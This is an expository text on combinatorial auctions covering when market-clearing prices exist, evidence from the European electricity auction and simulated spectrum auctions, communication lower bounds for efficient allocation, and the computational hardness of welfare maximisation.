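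The three-pairs market shows that an allocation can satisfy every bidder at prices with pair surcharges without maximizing welfare. If every item is free and each pair carries a surcharge of 1, each bidder is indifferent between its pair and a single item. The seller can give one bidder its pair and another the remaining item, for a welfare of 1. Giving each bidder one item also satisfies everyone, but the welfare is 0.

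Requiring also that the seller could not earn more at those prices by packaging the items differently excludes bad allocations, but then the three-pairs market has no equilibrium. Let P be the sum of the item prices and Q the sum of the pair charges. Selling everything in one bundle would bring in P + Q, and selling the items separately would bring in P, so the seller must earn at least the average, P + Q/2. Each bidder's utility is at least half of what it would get by buying its pair, and these halves sum to 1.50 − P − Q/2 over the three bidders. The seller's revenue and the bidders' utilities would therefore total at least 1.50, but the best allocation is worth only 1.

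### Clearing and failing are both stable

A seller may also want to know how often markets clear when nothing guarantees it. The question is meaningful in practice because small errors in the values usually can't change the answer.

The configuration program has finitely many corner solutions, and at least one of them is optimal. Suppose the best corner is an allocation of whole bundles, and its welfare exceeds that of every other corner by at least g. If there are n bidders and every value changes by at most ε, the welfare of any solution changes by at most nε, because each bidder's fractions add up to 1. The same allocation therefore stays optimal, and the market still clears, as long as 2nε is less than g.

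The same bound applies to markets that don't clear. If the best fractional welfare exceeds the best whole-bundle welfare by g, changing each of the n bidders' values by at most ε cannot make the market clear when 2nε is less than g. For the capped bidder and its two opponents, g is 0.50 and n is 3, so changes smaller than 1/12 cannot make the market clear.

As the two examples in the previous section showed, the markets that clear and those that do not each have positive volume. For almost every market, a small enough change in the values does not affect whether it clears, because two corner solutions tie only if the values satisfy an exact equation.

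How often a market clears depends on the distribution of bidders' values. In the two-item market, bidder A values the pair at t and a single item at nothing, while bidder B values either item at b and has no use for a second. The market clears if t is at least 2b. If t and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1/4. If t is uniform between 0 and 2, the probability rises to 1/2.

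### The European electricity auction

A daily auction sets electricity prices across most of Europe for each hour of the next day. Hübner (2026), in *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?*, examined the bids from nine countries on 281 days between March and December 2023.

Most bids are simple bids to buy or sell a quantity in one hour, and the auctioneer can accept them in part. The rest are block bids, which usually cover several hours. The auctioneer must either reject a block bid or accept at least a minimum share of it, often all of it. Only block bids can prevent an equilibrium. The auction's algorithm returns a Walrasian equilibrium whenever one exists, so Hübner could count the days on which each country had one, taking its imports and exports as given.

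| Country | Simple bids as a share of volume (median) | Days with an equilibrium, out of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 99.9% | 279 (99%) |
| Switzerland | 96.8% | 231 (82%) |
| Austria | 93.3% | 239 (85%) |
| Finland | 89.8% | 166 (59%) |
| France | 81.6% | 46 (16%) |
| Germany | 80.6% | 37 (13%) |
| Netherlands | 68.2% | 60 (21%) |
| Belgium | 66.2% | 108 (38%) |
| Great Britain | 63.6% | 15 (5%) |

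Countries with more simple bids tend to have more days in equilibrium, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Belgium is an exception, with far more equilibria than France or Germany despite a larger share of block bids.

These figures treat each country separately. Seven of the nine countries belong to a single coupled market, which can be in equilibrium only if every country in it is. That happened on at most 2 of the 281 days.

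Even without an equilibrium, the prices were usually close to clearing. Hübner added up the utility that participants missed by not getting what they wanted at the posted prices. In every country, this total was at most about 0.02% of welfare on 98% of days. The worst case, in Belgium, was about 0.13%.

### Why divisible bids help

Hübner explains the pattern with a bound on the probability of equilibrium. Call a participant convex if any mixture of two bundles it demands is also a bundle it demands. A simple bid is convex, and a block bid usually is not. Suppose a market has m goods and n participants, c of them convex. If the participants are random in a way explained below, an equilibrium exists with a probability of at least

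[c(c − 1)···(c − m + 1)] / [n(n − 1)···(n − m + 1)].

| Participants | Convex participants | Goods | Probability of equilibrium is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 70% |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 47% |
| 100 | 98 | 3 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 24 | 8% |

The proof first lets every participant receive mixtures of bundles, which ensures that balancing prices exist. The Shapley-Folkman lemma then implies that, at these prices, at most m participants need a mixture, while everyone else can have an ordinary bundle they demand. Convex participants are content with mixtures, so the original market is in equilibrium if everyone who needs a mixture is convex. To get a probability, Hübner assumes that the participants' preferences, once mixtures are allowed, are independent draws from the same distribution. Every group of m participants is then equally likely to be the group that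 may need mixtures, and the bound is the chance that a random group of m contains only convex participants.

Hübner gives an example with a single good. Buyers need exactly 5 units, and each supplier can produce up to 2 at its own cost per unit. Flexible suppliers can produce any amount up to 2, while the others must produce 2 or nothing. The two cheapest suppliers produce 2 each, leaving 1 unit for the third cheapest. An equilibrium exists only if that supplier is flexible. If 8 of 10 suppliers are flexible and costs are independent draws from the same distribution, an equilibrium exists with probability 80%.

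Real electricity bids do not meet these assumptions. A wind farm and a factory have different needs, the weather affects many bids at once, and block bids are typically much larger than simple ones. Given the numbers of bids in France and Germany, the formula puts the probability of an equilibrium above 65% for both, but equilibria occurred on 16% of days in France and 13% in Germany. The formula explains the direction of the pattern but can't predict how often a given country will be in equilibrium.

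The bound is also uninformative for an ordinary combinatorial auction, in which every item is indivisible. If no bidder is convex, c and the bound are both zero.

### Many copies of each item

The Shapley-Folkman argument is still useful for indivisible items when the seller has many copies of each. If there are m types of item, at most m bidders need mixtures, however many take part. With 10 types of item and 10,000 bidders, that is at most 10 bidders, or 0.1%. When the seller has only one copy of each item, the bound tells us nothing useful, because at most m bidders can win anything anyway.

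In the two-item market, bidder A values the pair at 3, bidder B values either item at 2, and the best fractional welfare is 3.50. Doubling the market gives two copies of each item, two bidders like A and two like B. If one A bidder gets a pair and each B bidder gets one item, welfare is 7. This equals the doubled market's best fractional welfare, and prices of 1.50 per item clear the market.

With three copies of everything, the best fractional allocation yields welfare of 10.50, but the best allocation of whole bundles yields only 10, so the market again fails to clear. The gap is 0.50 for every odd number of copies and zero for every even number, so larger markets don't always clear, but the gap shrinks as a share of welfare. Azevedo, Weyl and White proved that in the limit, with a continuum of buyers each too small to affect the market, clearing prices exist for any preferences over bundles.

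### Simulated spectrum auctions

Simulations give some evidence about auctions with complements and a moderate number of bidders. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) compared two auctions on four models of spectrum sales, with 100 random markets from each. The standard clock auction raised the price of every over-demanded item by 5% per round. The other trained a neural network on each bidder's past demands and used the networks to search for next-round prices that minimise the dual function f from the linear program while avoiding predicted excess demand. Both had up to 100 rounds, and the simulated bidders always reported their true demand.

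| Model | Items for sale | Bidders | Cleared by the standard auction | Cleared by the learning auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 18 licences | 7 | 3% | 56% |
| Local synergies | 18 licences | 6 | 0% | 26% |
| One region, based on British sales | 29 licences of 3 types | 7 | 8% | 13% |
| Many regions, based on Canadian sales | 2 or 3 copies each of 42 types | 10 | 0% | 0% |

In the first model, which has global synergies, each additional licence of interest raises a package's value by a percentage. In the second, neighbouring licences are complements. Both models therefore lie outside gross substitutes, but clearing prices existed in at least 56% of markets in the first and 26% in the second. These are lower bounds because an auction can fail to find clearing prices that exist. The standard auction failed to find existing clearing prices in at least 53 of the 100 markets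 with global synergies. For the many-region model, Soumalias and colleagues state that clearing prices never exist.

The British model has only three types of licence, yet it rarely cleared. Bidders who want blocks of identical units can cause this, as another example from Soumalias and colleagues shows. One bidder would pay 6 for six units of a single good, and another would pay 3 for one unit or 5 for five. With 10 units for sale, the two bidders demand 11 at any unit price between 0 and 0.50, and at most 7 at any price above it. At exactly 0.50 they demand either 7 or 11, so no price makes demand equal supply.

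The auctions still produced good allocations. In the many-region model, the clock bids alone achieved 92.4% of the best possible welfare in the standard auction and 93.0% in the learning auction. In the British model, both exceeded 99%. In *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Linear Prices*, Pikovsky, Shabalin and Bichler simulated auctions with item prices, including 250 with synergies between items, 264 for transport routes and 160 for airport slots. Welfare fell as complementarities grew stronger but remained relatively high. They did not report how often prices cleared, and their bidders bid on every profitable package, not just their favorite.

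### What "rarely" can mean

Few natural classes of valuations guarantee a Walrasian equilibrium. Outside gross substitutes, the known guarantees require either bidders who agree on which items go together or a market with only two buyers.

Neither this nor the zero volume of the gross substitutes class makes clearing prices rare in actual markets. Clearing prices were found in none of the simulated many-region auctions but on 99% of days in Poland, and their frequency varies with the bidders, the number of goods and the method used to search for prices. To learn how often its own market will clear, a seller has to run the test on bidders like the ones it expects.

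## How much bidders must communicate to find the best allocation

To run the Bikhchandani-Mamer test or choose an allocation, an auctioneer needs information that only the bidders have. Describing one bidder's full valuation takes 2ᵐ − 1 numbers. Designers of iterative auctions hope to avoid most of this communication by asking only about the bundles that matter. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, under any auction design, finding the best allocation in the worst case takes at least as much communication as describing one bidder's full valuation.

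### Counting only messages

The model assumes that each bidder knows only its own valuation. A protocol specifies who speaks next, what each bidder says given its valuation and the messages so far, and which allocation results. The bidders follow the protocol truthfully, and everyone has unlimited computing power. A protocol's communication is the number of bits, or of real numbers, that the bidders send in the worst case. Real auctions must also deal with dishonest bidders and limited computing power, so they need at least as much communication as the model does.

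Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, gives an example with one item and two bidders, who each value it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. If both report their values, they send four bits. If bidder 1 reports its value and bidder 2 then names the winner, they send three. Two bits are enough if bidder 1 says only whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). After "low", bidder 2 takes the item unless its own value is 0. After "high", bidder 2 takes the item only if its value is 3. One bit is too few because the winner would depend on only one bidder's value.

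### Checking an announced allocation

There are too many possible protocols to examine one by one, so Nisan and Segal studied the easier task of verifying that an allocation is optimal. Suppose someone who knows all the valuations publicly announces an allocation and a message intended to prove that it is optimal. Each bidder checks the message against its own valuation and accepts or rejects it. If every bidder accepts, the allocation must be optimal. In a Walrasian equilibrium, the message is a list of clearing prices, and each bidder accepts if its bundle is one it demands at those prices.

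Verifying that an allocation is best never takes more communication than finding it. For any protocol that finds the best allocation, the announcer can read out all the messages the bidders would have sent, and each bidder can check its own messages. Any lower bound on the communication needed for verification therefore also applies to every such protocol.

The proofs use the fact that each bidder decides whether to accept a message based only on their own valuation. Suppose two bidders accept a message when their valuations are v₁ and v₂, and also when they are w₁ and w₂. Then they also accept it when their valuations are v₁ and w₂, or w₁ and v₂, so the announced allocation must be optimal in all four cases.

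### Why any protocol reveals prices

Nisan and Segal showed that any message proving an allocation optimal contains enough information to calculate prices that support it. These are more general than item prices. They consist of a price pᵢ(S) for every bidder i and bundle S, such that

- each bidder's bundle maximises vᵢ(S) − pᵢ(S);
- no other allocation would earn the seller more at these prices.

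Prices of this kind always exist, since the seller can charge each bidder its exact value for every bundle, but the seller would first have to know all the valuations. The theorem applies to any protocol that finds the best allocation, even one in which nobody mentions a price.

Suppose the messages prove that the allocation S₁, …, Sₙ is optimal. We can then calculate prices from the messages. Several valuations vᵢ may be consistent with what bidder i said. For each bundle T, let pᵢ(T) be the largest value of vᵢ(T) − vᵢ(Sᵢ) among those valuations. This sets the price of Sᵢ to zero, but adding a constant to all of a bidder's prices would not change which bundle the bidder prefers. Bidder i has no reason to switch to T, because T costs at least as much as the extra value the bidder would get from it.

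The seller earns zero from the allocation S₁, …, Sₙ and the sum of the prices pᵢ(Tᵢ) from any other allocation T₁, …, Tₙ. Each of these prices comes from some valuation consistent with that bidder's messages, and since each bidder decides alone, all these valuations could occur together. The sum would then equal the welfare gained by switching from S₁, …, Sₙ to T₁, …, Tₙ. This gain cannot be positive, because the messages prove that S₁, …, Sₙ is optimal for these valuations too.

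In the one-item example, suppose bidder 1 says "high" and bidder 2 gives bidder 1 the item. Bidder 1's value is then at least 2 and bidder 2's is at most 2, so a price of 2 clears the market. The protocol's other three outcomes give market-clearing prices of 0, 1 and 3 in the same way.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices economise on communication by summarising knowledge too scattered to send to a central planner. In the 1970s, Hurwicz, and Mount and Reiter, showed that for divisible goods and convex preferences, no continuous method can verify an efficient allocation using fewer numbers than Walrasian prices require. Their results left open whether some other kind of method could work without prices. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extended the theorem to goals such as stable matching, where the counterpart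 of a price list is a set of options from which each participant may choose.

### Prices for each bidder and each bundle

A short list of item prices can replace a lot of information about preferences when goods are divisible, but when they are indivisible, the supporting prices may have to differ by both bidder and bundle. An example is the earlier two-item market, where bidder A would pay 3, but only for the pair, and bidder B would pay 2 for either item. The best allocation gives A the pair.

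Suppose first that the seller sets a price for each bundle but charges both bidders the same prices. Each item must cost at least 2 to keep B from buying it, so the two items priced separately would bring in at least 4. But A will pay at most 3 for the pair, so the seller would rather sell the items separately.

Now suppose the seller can charge each bidder different item prices. B's price for each item must still be at least 2. The seller prefers to sell both items to A only if A's price for each is at least as high as B's, so the pair costs A at least 4, which is too much.

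Prices that depend on both the bidder and the bundle do clear the market. The seller can charge A 3 for the pair and nothing for a single item, and charge B 2 for any purchase. Both bidders are content, and the seller earns 3 by selling the pair to A but only 2 by splitting it.

Blumrosen and Nisan, in *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions*, found a similar limit on auctions in which prices only rise. If such an auction prices only individual items, or offers every bidder the same prices, it cannot find the best allocation in some markets, even if the auctioneer uses everything it learned. In the worst case, the auction secures at most 4/√m of the best welfare with m items, or 10% with 1,600 items.

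### A partner for every valuation

To find out how many prices a protocol may have to reveal, Nisan and Segal paired each valuation with another that makes every allocation equally good. Let M be the set of all items. The dual of a valuation v is

ṽ(S) = v(M) − v(M \ S),

where M \ S is the set of items not in S. The dual is also a valuation. It is zero for the empty bundle, and it never falls as S grows, because fewer items are then left outside S.

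If bidder 1 has valuation v and gets S, and bidder 2 has valuation ṽ and gets the rest, welfare is

v(S) + ṽ(M \ S) = v(S) + v(M) − v(S) = v(M).

The total value does not depend on S, so every way of dividing all the items is optimal. For example, bidder A wants only the pair, and the dual of A's valuation is worth 3 for a, for b or for both. A's partner is therefore a unit-demand bidder, and every division of the two items between them is worth 3.

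Take two different valuations, v and w. Suppose the same message verifies the same division, S for bidder 1 and M \ S for bidder 2, both when the bidders' valuations are v and ṽ and when they are w and w̃. Each bidder decides whether to accept the message from their own valuation alone, so both must also accept it when the valuations are v and w̃, or w and ṽ.

With v and w̃, giving bidder 1 some bundle T and bidder 2 the rest yields v(T) + w(M) − w(T). Since S is optimal, for every T

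v(S) − w(S) ≥ v(T) − w(T).

With w and ṽ, the same reasoning gives

w(S) − v(S) ≥ w(T) − v(T).

Together, these inequalities mean that v(T) − w(T) is the same for every T. This difference is zero when T is empty, so it is always zero, and v and w are the same valuation. Two different pairs therefore cannot share a message.

A protocol needs a separate message for every possible v, so its messages must be able to carry 2ᵐ − 1 independent numbers. When all divisions are tied, the only prices that support one of them are bidder 1's own values, up to a constant, so the protocol reveals a price for every bundle.

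Someone could pack many real numbers into one by interleaving their digits. Nisan and Segal exclude this trick because a tiny error in the combined number could completely change its meaning.

For two bidders, the bound is essentially exact, because bidder 1 can send its whole valuation and bidder 2 can then compute and announce the best allocation. The bound also holds for more bidders, since all but two might value everything at zero. With n bidders, it is enough for all but one to report their full valuations, which takes (n − 1)(2ᵐ − 1) numbers. Nisan and Segal left open the exact requirement for three or more bidders.

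### Doing better than selling everything together

The proof above concerns exact optimality, so an auctioneer might hope to reduce communication by accepting a slightly worse allocation. With two bidders, the auctioneer can sell all the items as a single bundle to whoever values it more, which takes very little communication. Neither bidder can get more value from any allocation than the winner gets from the bundle, so this sale achieves at least half the best welfare.

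Guaranteeing more than half of the maximum total value can take communication exponential in the number of items, m. Suppose m is even and each bidder values every bundle at either 0 or 1. Bundles with fewer than m/2 items are worth 0, and those with more than m/2 are worth 1. A bidder can value each of the (m choose m/2) bundles with exactly m/2 items at 0 or 1, independently of the others.

The dual of such a valuation has the same form, so the earlier proof applies. Each possible valuation needs its own message, which takes at least (m choose m/2) bits. In this market, the best welfare is either 1 or 2. If it is 2, any worse allocation yields at most half of that. A protocol that always achieves more than half of the best welfare must therefore find the best allocation.

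With n bidders, selling all the items together achieves at least 1/n of the best welfare. To show that improving on this can also require a lot of communication, Nisan and Segal start with a list of t ways to divide all the items among the n bidders. They choose the divisions so that any two bidders' shares from different divisions overlap. Each bidder privately likes some of the divisions. Its value is 1 if it receives its share from a division it likes, and 0 otherwise.

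If all the bidders like the same division, that division gives a welfare of n. If no two bidders like the same division, satisfying two of them would require shares from different divisions, which overlap, so the best welfare is at most 1. A protocol that guarantees more than 1/n of the best welfare has to distinguish these two cases, which takes at least about 0.69t/n bits.

The list can be long if its divisions are chosen at random. One bidder's share in one division and another bidder's share in a different division have no items in common with probability (1 − 1/n²)ᵐ, which is tiny when m is much larger than n². The list can therefore contain about e^(m/2n²)/n divisions, which gives a lower bound of about 0.69e^(m/2n²)/n² bits.

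With three bidders, the bound is about 345 million bits for 400 items but less than one bit for 40 items, which is too weak to be useful. Simple protocols can also do better than 1/n when there are many bidders relative to the number of items, but for general valuations no protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/√m, as Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025) note in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*.

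### What the bound means for 40 items

The two-bidder bound is large even for a medium-sized auction. With 40 items, there are (40 choose 20) = 137,846,528,820 bundles of 20 items, so guaranteeing more than half the best welfare can take about 138 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. Nisan and Segal calculate that a typist entering 200 characters a minute, at 8 bits each, would need 164 years to type that much. The same bound applies with more than two bidders, because the others may value everything at zero.

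A computer could send the data much faster than a person could type it. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, 16 gigabytes would take about 23 minutes. But with 60 items, the bound is about 118 quadrillion bits, which would take more than 37 years over the same connection. The bidder would also have to work out its value for all those bundles first, and the model does not count this effort.

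Nisan and Segal argue that communication is a more serious obstacle in practice than computation. Unlike NP-hardness, their bounds give a definite minimum amount of communication for each m and do not depend on an unproved assumption. When they wrote, software could already find optimal allocations for hundreds of items. The two obstacles can occur separately. A single-minded bidder can describe its valuation with one bundle and one number, but finding the best allocation for many such bidders is still NP-hard.

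### Valuations that need less communication

The bounds for general valuations use bidders with strong complementarities. For more restricted classes, the information needed to verify a best allocation between two bidders varies enormously.

| Valuations | Numbers needed in the worst case | With 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| General | 2ᵐ − 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| Submodular | At least (m choose m/2) − 1 | At least 138 billion |
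| Gross substitutes | m | 40 |
| Identical items | m | 40 |

**Submodular valuations.** The dual of a submodular valuation is not submodular unless both are additive, so the proof needs a different valuation for the second bidder. In an example with four items, bidder 1 values any single item at 0.50, each pair at between 0.75 and 1, and any three or four items at 1. This valuation is submodular whatever value in that range each pair has. Bidder 2 has the same values for one, three and four items, but values each pair at 1.75 minus bidder 1's value for the other two items. Every division into two pairs is then worth 1.75, while giving three items to one bidder and one item to the other is worth only 1.50.

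As before, several allocations tie for best, and the bidders cannot verify any of them without revealing bidder 1's values for the pairs. Adding the same amount to all these values would not change which division is best, so the bidders must communicate one fewer number than there are pairs. For m items, the same construction requires (m choose m/2) − 1 numbers.

The differences between allocations in this construction shrink as m grows, so it shows only that very close approximations require a lot of communication. Guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/(2m) of the best welfare takes at least (m choose m/2) − 1 bits. With 40 items, that fraction is 98.75%. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary, later work lowered it to about 82% for large markets.

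For subadditive bidders, the limit is again one half. *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) proved that with two such bidders and m items, guaranteeing more than 1/2 + 6/log₂ m of the best welfare takes exponential communication. This fraction is below 1 only when there are more than 4,096 items, so the theorem describes how the problem grows but gives no bound for an auction of 40 items.

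**Gross substitutes.** An additive valuation is its own dual, so the lower bound for gross substitutes is at least m numbers. Clearing prices meet this bound exactly because m item prices are enough to verify the best allocation. The linear programming method described earlier finds that allocation with communication that grows only polynomially with m, n and the number of digits in the values. The auctioneer does not need to learn the full valuations, which can still take exponentially many numbers to describe.

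**Identical items.** If bidders care only about how many items they get, a valuation has m numbers, one for each quantity. The dual of such a valuation has the same form, so finding the exact optimum can again require as much information as one full valuation. A good approximation takes far less communication. Suppose two bidders compete for a million identical units, and the higher of their values for all the units is 1. Each rounds its values to the nearest 0.01 and reports the quantities at which the rounded value rises. Each bidder reports at most 100 quantities, and each quantity takes 20 bits, so 4,000 bits are enough to find an allocation with at least 98% of the best possible welfare.

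If each extra unit also adds no more value than the last, a single price per unit clears the market. The bidders can then find the exact best allocation with communication that grows only polynomially with n and the number of digits in m.

### Getting truthful answers

The model assumes that bidders follow the protocol truthfully. Nisan and Segal show that payments can give them a reason to do so with little extra communication. After the protocol has chosen an allocation, each bidder reports its value for its bundle, and the auctioneer pays each bidder the sum of the others' reported values. Every bidder then gains the total welfare, so if the others are truthful, it does best by being truthful too.

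These payments would be very expensive for the auctioneer. The auctioneer can recover the money by charging each bidder the best welfare the others could reach without that bidder, which turns the payments into VCG payments. Calculating them requires running the protocol again without each bidder in turn, so the communication grows by a factor of at most n + 1.

Truth-telling is then a best response to truthful opponents, but it may not be best against every strategy. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, illustrate this with a second-price auction in which the bidders bid publicly in turn. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10, and bidder 2 plans to bid 9 if bidder 1 bids 10, and 0 otherwise. Bidder 1 then pays 9 if it bids its true value, but wins for nothing if it bids 11.

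Requiring truth-telling to be each bidder's best strategy, whatever the others do, can greatly increase the communication an auction needs. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that with gross substitutes valuations and public messages, any deterministic auction that meets this requirement and always finds the best allocation needs exponential communication, even with two bidders.

Running a simple auction and relying on strategic bidding to reach a good outcome does not avoid the communication bounds, as Roughgarden shows in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. In an approximate equilibrium, no bidder can gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy. Every auction with a limited number of strategies has an approximate equilibrium with a short description, and each bidder can check its own part of it. If such equilibria always had high welfare relative to the best allocation,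 announcing one with low welfare would be a short proof that no allocation does much better. For general valuations, no such short proof exists in the worst case, so some of these equilibria must have relatively low welfare. The limit on strategies still allows auctions that sell all the items separately at the same time.

### Finding the best allocation by asking about prices

Any protocol that finds the best allocation reveals supporting prices, but asking bidders what they would buy at various prices may still be a poor way to find it. *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries* (Nisan and Segal, 2004) gives an example with two bidders who have the 0-or-1 valuations described above, in which only the values of bundles with exactly half the items are in doubt. A division of the items into two equal halves is acceptable to a bidder if the half that bidder receives is worth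 1 to them. Everyone knows in advance that each bidder accepts more than half of these divisions, so at least one division is acceptable to both.

A protocol can find a division acceptable to both bidders by repeatedly halving the list. It splits the remaining divisions into two groups of nearly equal size, and each bidder reports how many it accepts in each group. In at least one group, the two bidders' counts add up to more than the number of divisions in that group, so both must accept at least one of the same divisions. The protocol keeps that group and repeats. With 40 items, this takes fewer than 6,000 bits.

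Demand queries can do far worse, even if every bundle has its own price. Each answer names only one bundle and, in the worst case, rules out only one division for the other bidder. Nisan and Segal proved that any protocol limited to demand queries may need at least half as many queries as there are divisions, minus one. With 40 items, that is about 69 billion queries. The same is true of value queries.

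### Average cases

All these bounds describe the worst case, but an auctioneer may care more about typical bidders. Nisan and Segal's 2006 paper also considers average welfare when valuations are drawn at random. They proved that for any number of bidders n and items m, there is a distribution of valuations for which achieving more than 1/n of the best welfare on average requires an expected number of bits that grows exponentially with m when n is fixed.

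Their proof shows that this distribution exists without constructing it explicitly. Even protocols that use random choices and sometimes make mistakes need exponential communication on the hardest inputs. If every distribution had a protocol that used little communication and worked well on average, then by the minimax theorem of game theory, some random mixture of such protocols would use little communication and work well on every input. That is impossible, so at least one distribution must be hard. Nisan and Segal write that they "do not claim" such distributions "to be realistic".

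In these distributions, one bidder's valuation may depend on the other's. Nisan and Segal proved a weaker result for two bidders with independent valuations. For some such distributions, achieving 99.5% of the best welfare on average takes exponential communication, but their proof does not rule out achieving 99% on average with far less communication.

Correlation between the bidders' valuations can greatly affect the number of queries needed. In the example with demand queries, suppose each bidder accepts just over half of the equal divisions, chosen at random. If the choices are independent, the auctioneer can ask both bidders about each division in turn until one is acceptable to both. Each division has at least a one-in-four chance of being acceptable to both, so this takes at most eight queries on average, however many items there are. If the choices are correlated so that exactly two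 divisions are acceptable to both, the expected number of queries grows exponentially with m.

An average-case bound is therefore only as relevant as the distribution it assumes. Soumalias and colleagues, for instance, simulated spectrum auctions that reached good allocations within 100 rounds of item prices. Nisan and Segal argue that anyone proposing an auction design should have to identify the valuations or distributions for which it works well.

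## Why the best allocation is hard to compute, and why that rules out clearing prices

The communication bounds rely on valuations that take a huge amount of data to describe, but many bidders have valuations simple enough to write on a single line. Even after the auctioneer has collected these descriptions and no more communication is needed, it still has to find the best allocation, and two bidders can divide 40 items in about 1.1 trillion ways.

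### Choosing bundles that do not overlap

A single-minded bidder wants one particular bundle and would pay up to a fixed amount for it. If that amount is 1 for every bidder, the best allocation satisfies as many bidders as possible, and two bidders can both win only if their bundles have no item in common. Finding this allocation is the set packing problem, which is NP-hard, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers it can check in polynomial time.

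Roughgarden proves that set packing is hard by reducing the independent set problem to it. That problem asks for the largest set of nodes in a network with no link between any two of them. The reduction turns each link into an item and each node into a bidder who would pay 1 for the bundle of all the links that touch it. Two bundles overlap exactly when a link joins their nodes, so the largest possible group of winners is the largest independent set. For example, a triangle of three nodes becomes the three-pairs market.

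Even an allocation roughly as good as the best one is hard to find. Zuckerman proved that in a network of k nodes, it is NP-hard to approximate the largest independent set within a factor of k^(1−ε), for any ε above zero. The network has fewer than k²/2 links, so the number of items in the auction, m, is also below k²/2, which makes k larger than √m. It is therefore NP-hard to guarantee more than about 1/√m of the best welfare. Lehmann and colleagues credit this bound to Sandholm and to separate work by Daniel Lehmann and others.

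For 10,000 items, 1/√m is 1%. The bound describes how the guarantee must shrink as auctions grow, so it doesn't mean an auctioneer with 10,000 items will do that badly. Limits on communication give a bound of the same order for general valuations, but these single-minded bidders have almost nothing to communicate.

### Two bidders with a cap

Finding the best allocation can be hard even without complements. Suppose five items have values 3, 5, 6, 4 and 2, which add up to 20. Two bidders each value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, capped at 10. Both valuations are budget-additive and therefore submodular.

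Any value above the cap is lost. If bidder 1's items add up to s and bidder 2 gets the rest, welfare is 20 − |s − 10|.

| Bidder 1's items | Their sum | Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 6, 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 6, 5 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 6, 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Welfare reaches 20 only if the items split into two equal halves, and the only such split gives one bidder 6 and 4 and the other 5, 3 and 2. The auctioneer misses this split by taking the natural shortcut of handing out the items from largest to smallest, always to the bidder with less so far. One bidder gets 6 and 3 and the other gets 5 and 4, so both have 9. The last item then takes one of them to 11, and welfare is 19.

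The same construction works for any list of whole numbers. If both bidders are capped at half the total, the best welfare equals the total exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so finding the best welfare for two submodular bidders is NP-hard.

Lehmann and colleagues proved this with a slightly different market in which only one bidder has a binding cap. Bidder 1 values each item at its listed number. Bidder 2 values each item at twice that number, up to a cap of 2t on the total. Moving an item to bidder 2 raises welfare until bidder 2's listed numbers add up to t, and lowers it after that. The best welfare therefore equals the sum of all the listed numbers plus t exactly when some of the numbers add up to t. With the five items above and t = 7, giving bidder 2 the items listed at 5 and 2 yields welfare of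 14 + 13 = 27. Bidder 1's valuation is additive and so satisfies gross substitutes, which means that one bidder outside that class is enough to make the problem hard.

Clearing prices are easy to find in the five-item market with two capped bidders. If each item's price equals its worth, every bundle worth up to 10 gives a bidder zero utility, so both halves of the even split are demanded bundles. But every other bundle worth up to 10 is too, so the prices do not help the auctioneer find the split.

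### Why the number of digits matters

A computer can find an even split quickly if the values are small. It goes through the items one at a time and keeps a list of the sums they can make, dropping any above the cap of 10. After the item worth 3, the list is 0 and 3. The item worth 5 adds 5 and 8, and the item worth 6 adds 6 and 9. The search stops at the item worth 4, which combines with the 6 to make 10.

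The list has at most one entry for each whole number from zero to the cap. Forty items worth up to a million each would take at most about 800 million steps, which is little work for a computer. If the values have 30 digits, the list can double with almost every item. NP-hardness concerns how the running time grows with the number of digits, and each extra digit makes the bound on the list ten times larger.

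With long numbers, it is faster to split the items into two groups, list every sum in each group, and look for two sums, one from each list, that add up to half the total. This takes roughly 2^(m/2) steps for m items. With 40 items, each list has about a million entries. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a faster algorithm for subset sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given target. It takes on the order of 2^(0.49m) steps, which is still exponential. For 100 items, that reduces 2⁵⁰ steps to 2⁴⁹, ignoring constant factors.

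### From guaranteed prices to a fast algorithm

If a class of valuations guarantees clearing prices, computing the best welfare cannot be much harder than working out what one bidder would buy. The demand problem is to find a demanded bundle, given one valuation and a list of item prices. The welfare problem is to find the best welfare, given a valuation for each bidder. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved that if every market with valuations from a class has clearing prices, then a polynomial-time method for the demand problem gives one for the welfare problem.

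The proof combines the Bikhchandani-Mamer test with the ellipsoid method:

1. Since every market in the class clears, the best welfare with whole bundles always equals the best fractional welfare.
2. The ellipsoid method finds the best fractional welfare using a polynomial number of demand queries.
3. The auctioneer knows the valuations, so it can answer each query itself by solving the demand problem.

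The auctioneer then knows the best welfare but may not have an allocation that achieves it. The number alone is enough for a hardness argument. In the five-item market, for example, we can tell whether the items split evenly if we know whether the best welfare is 20.

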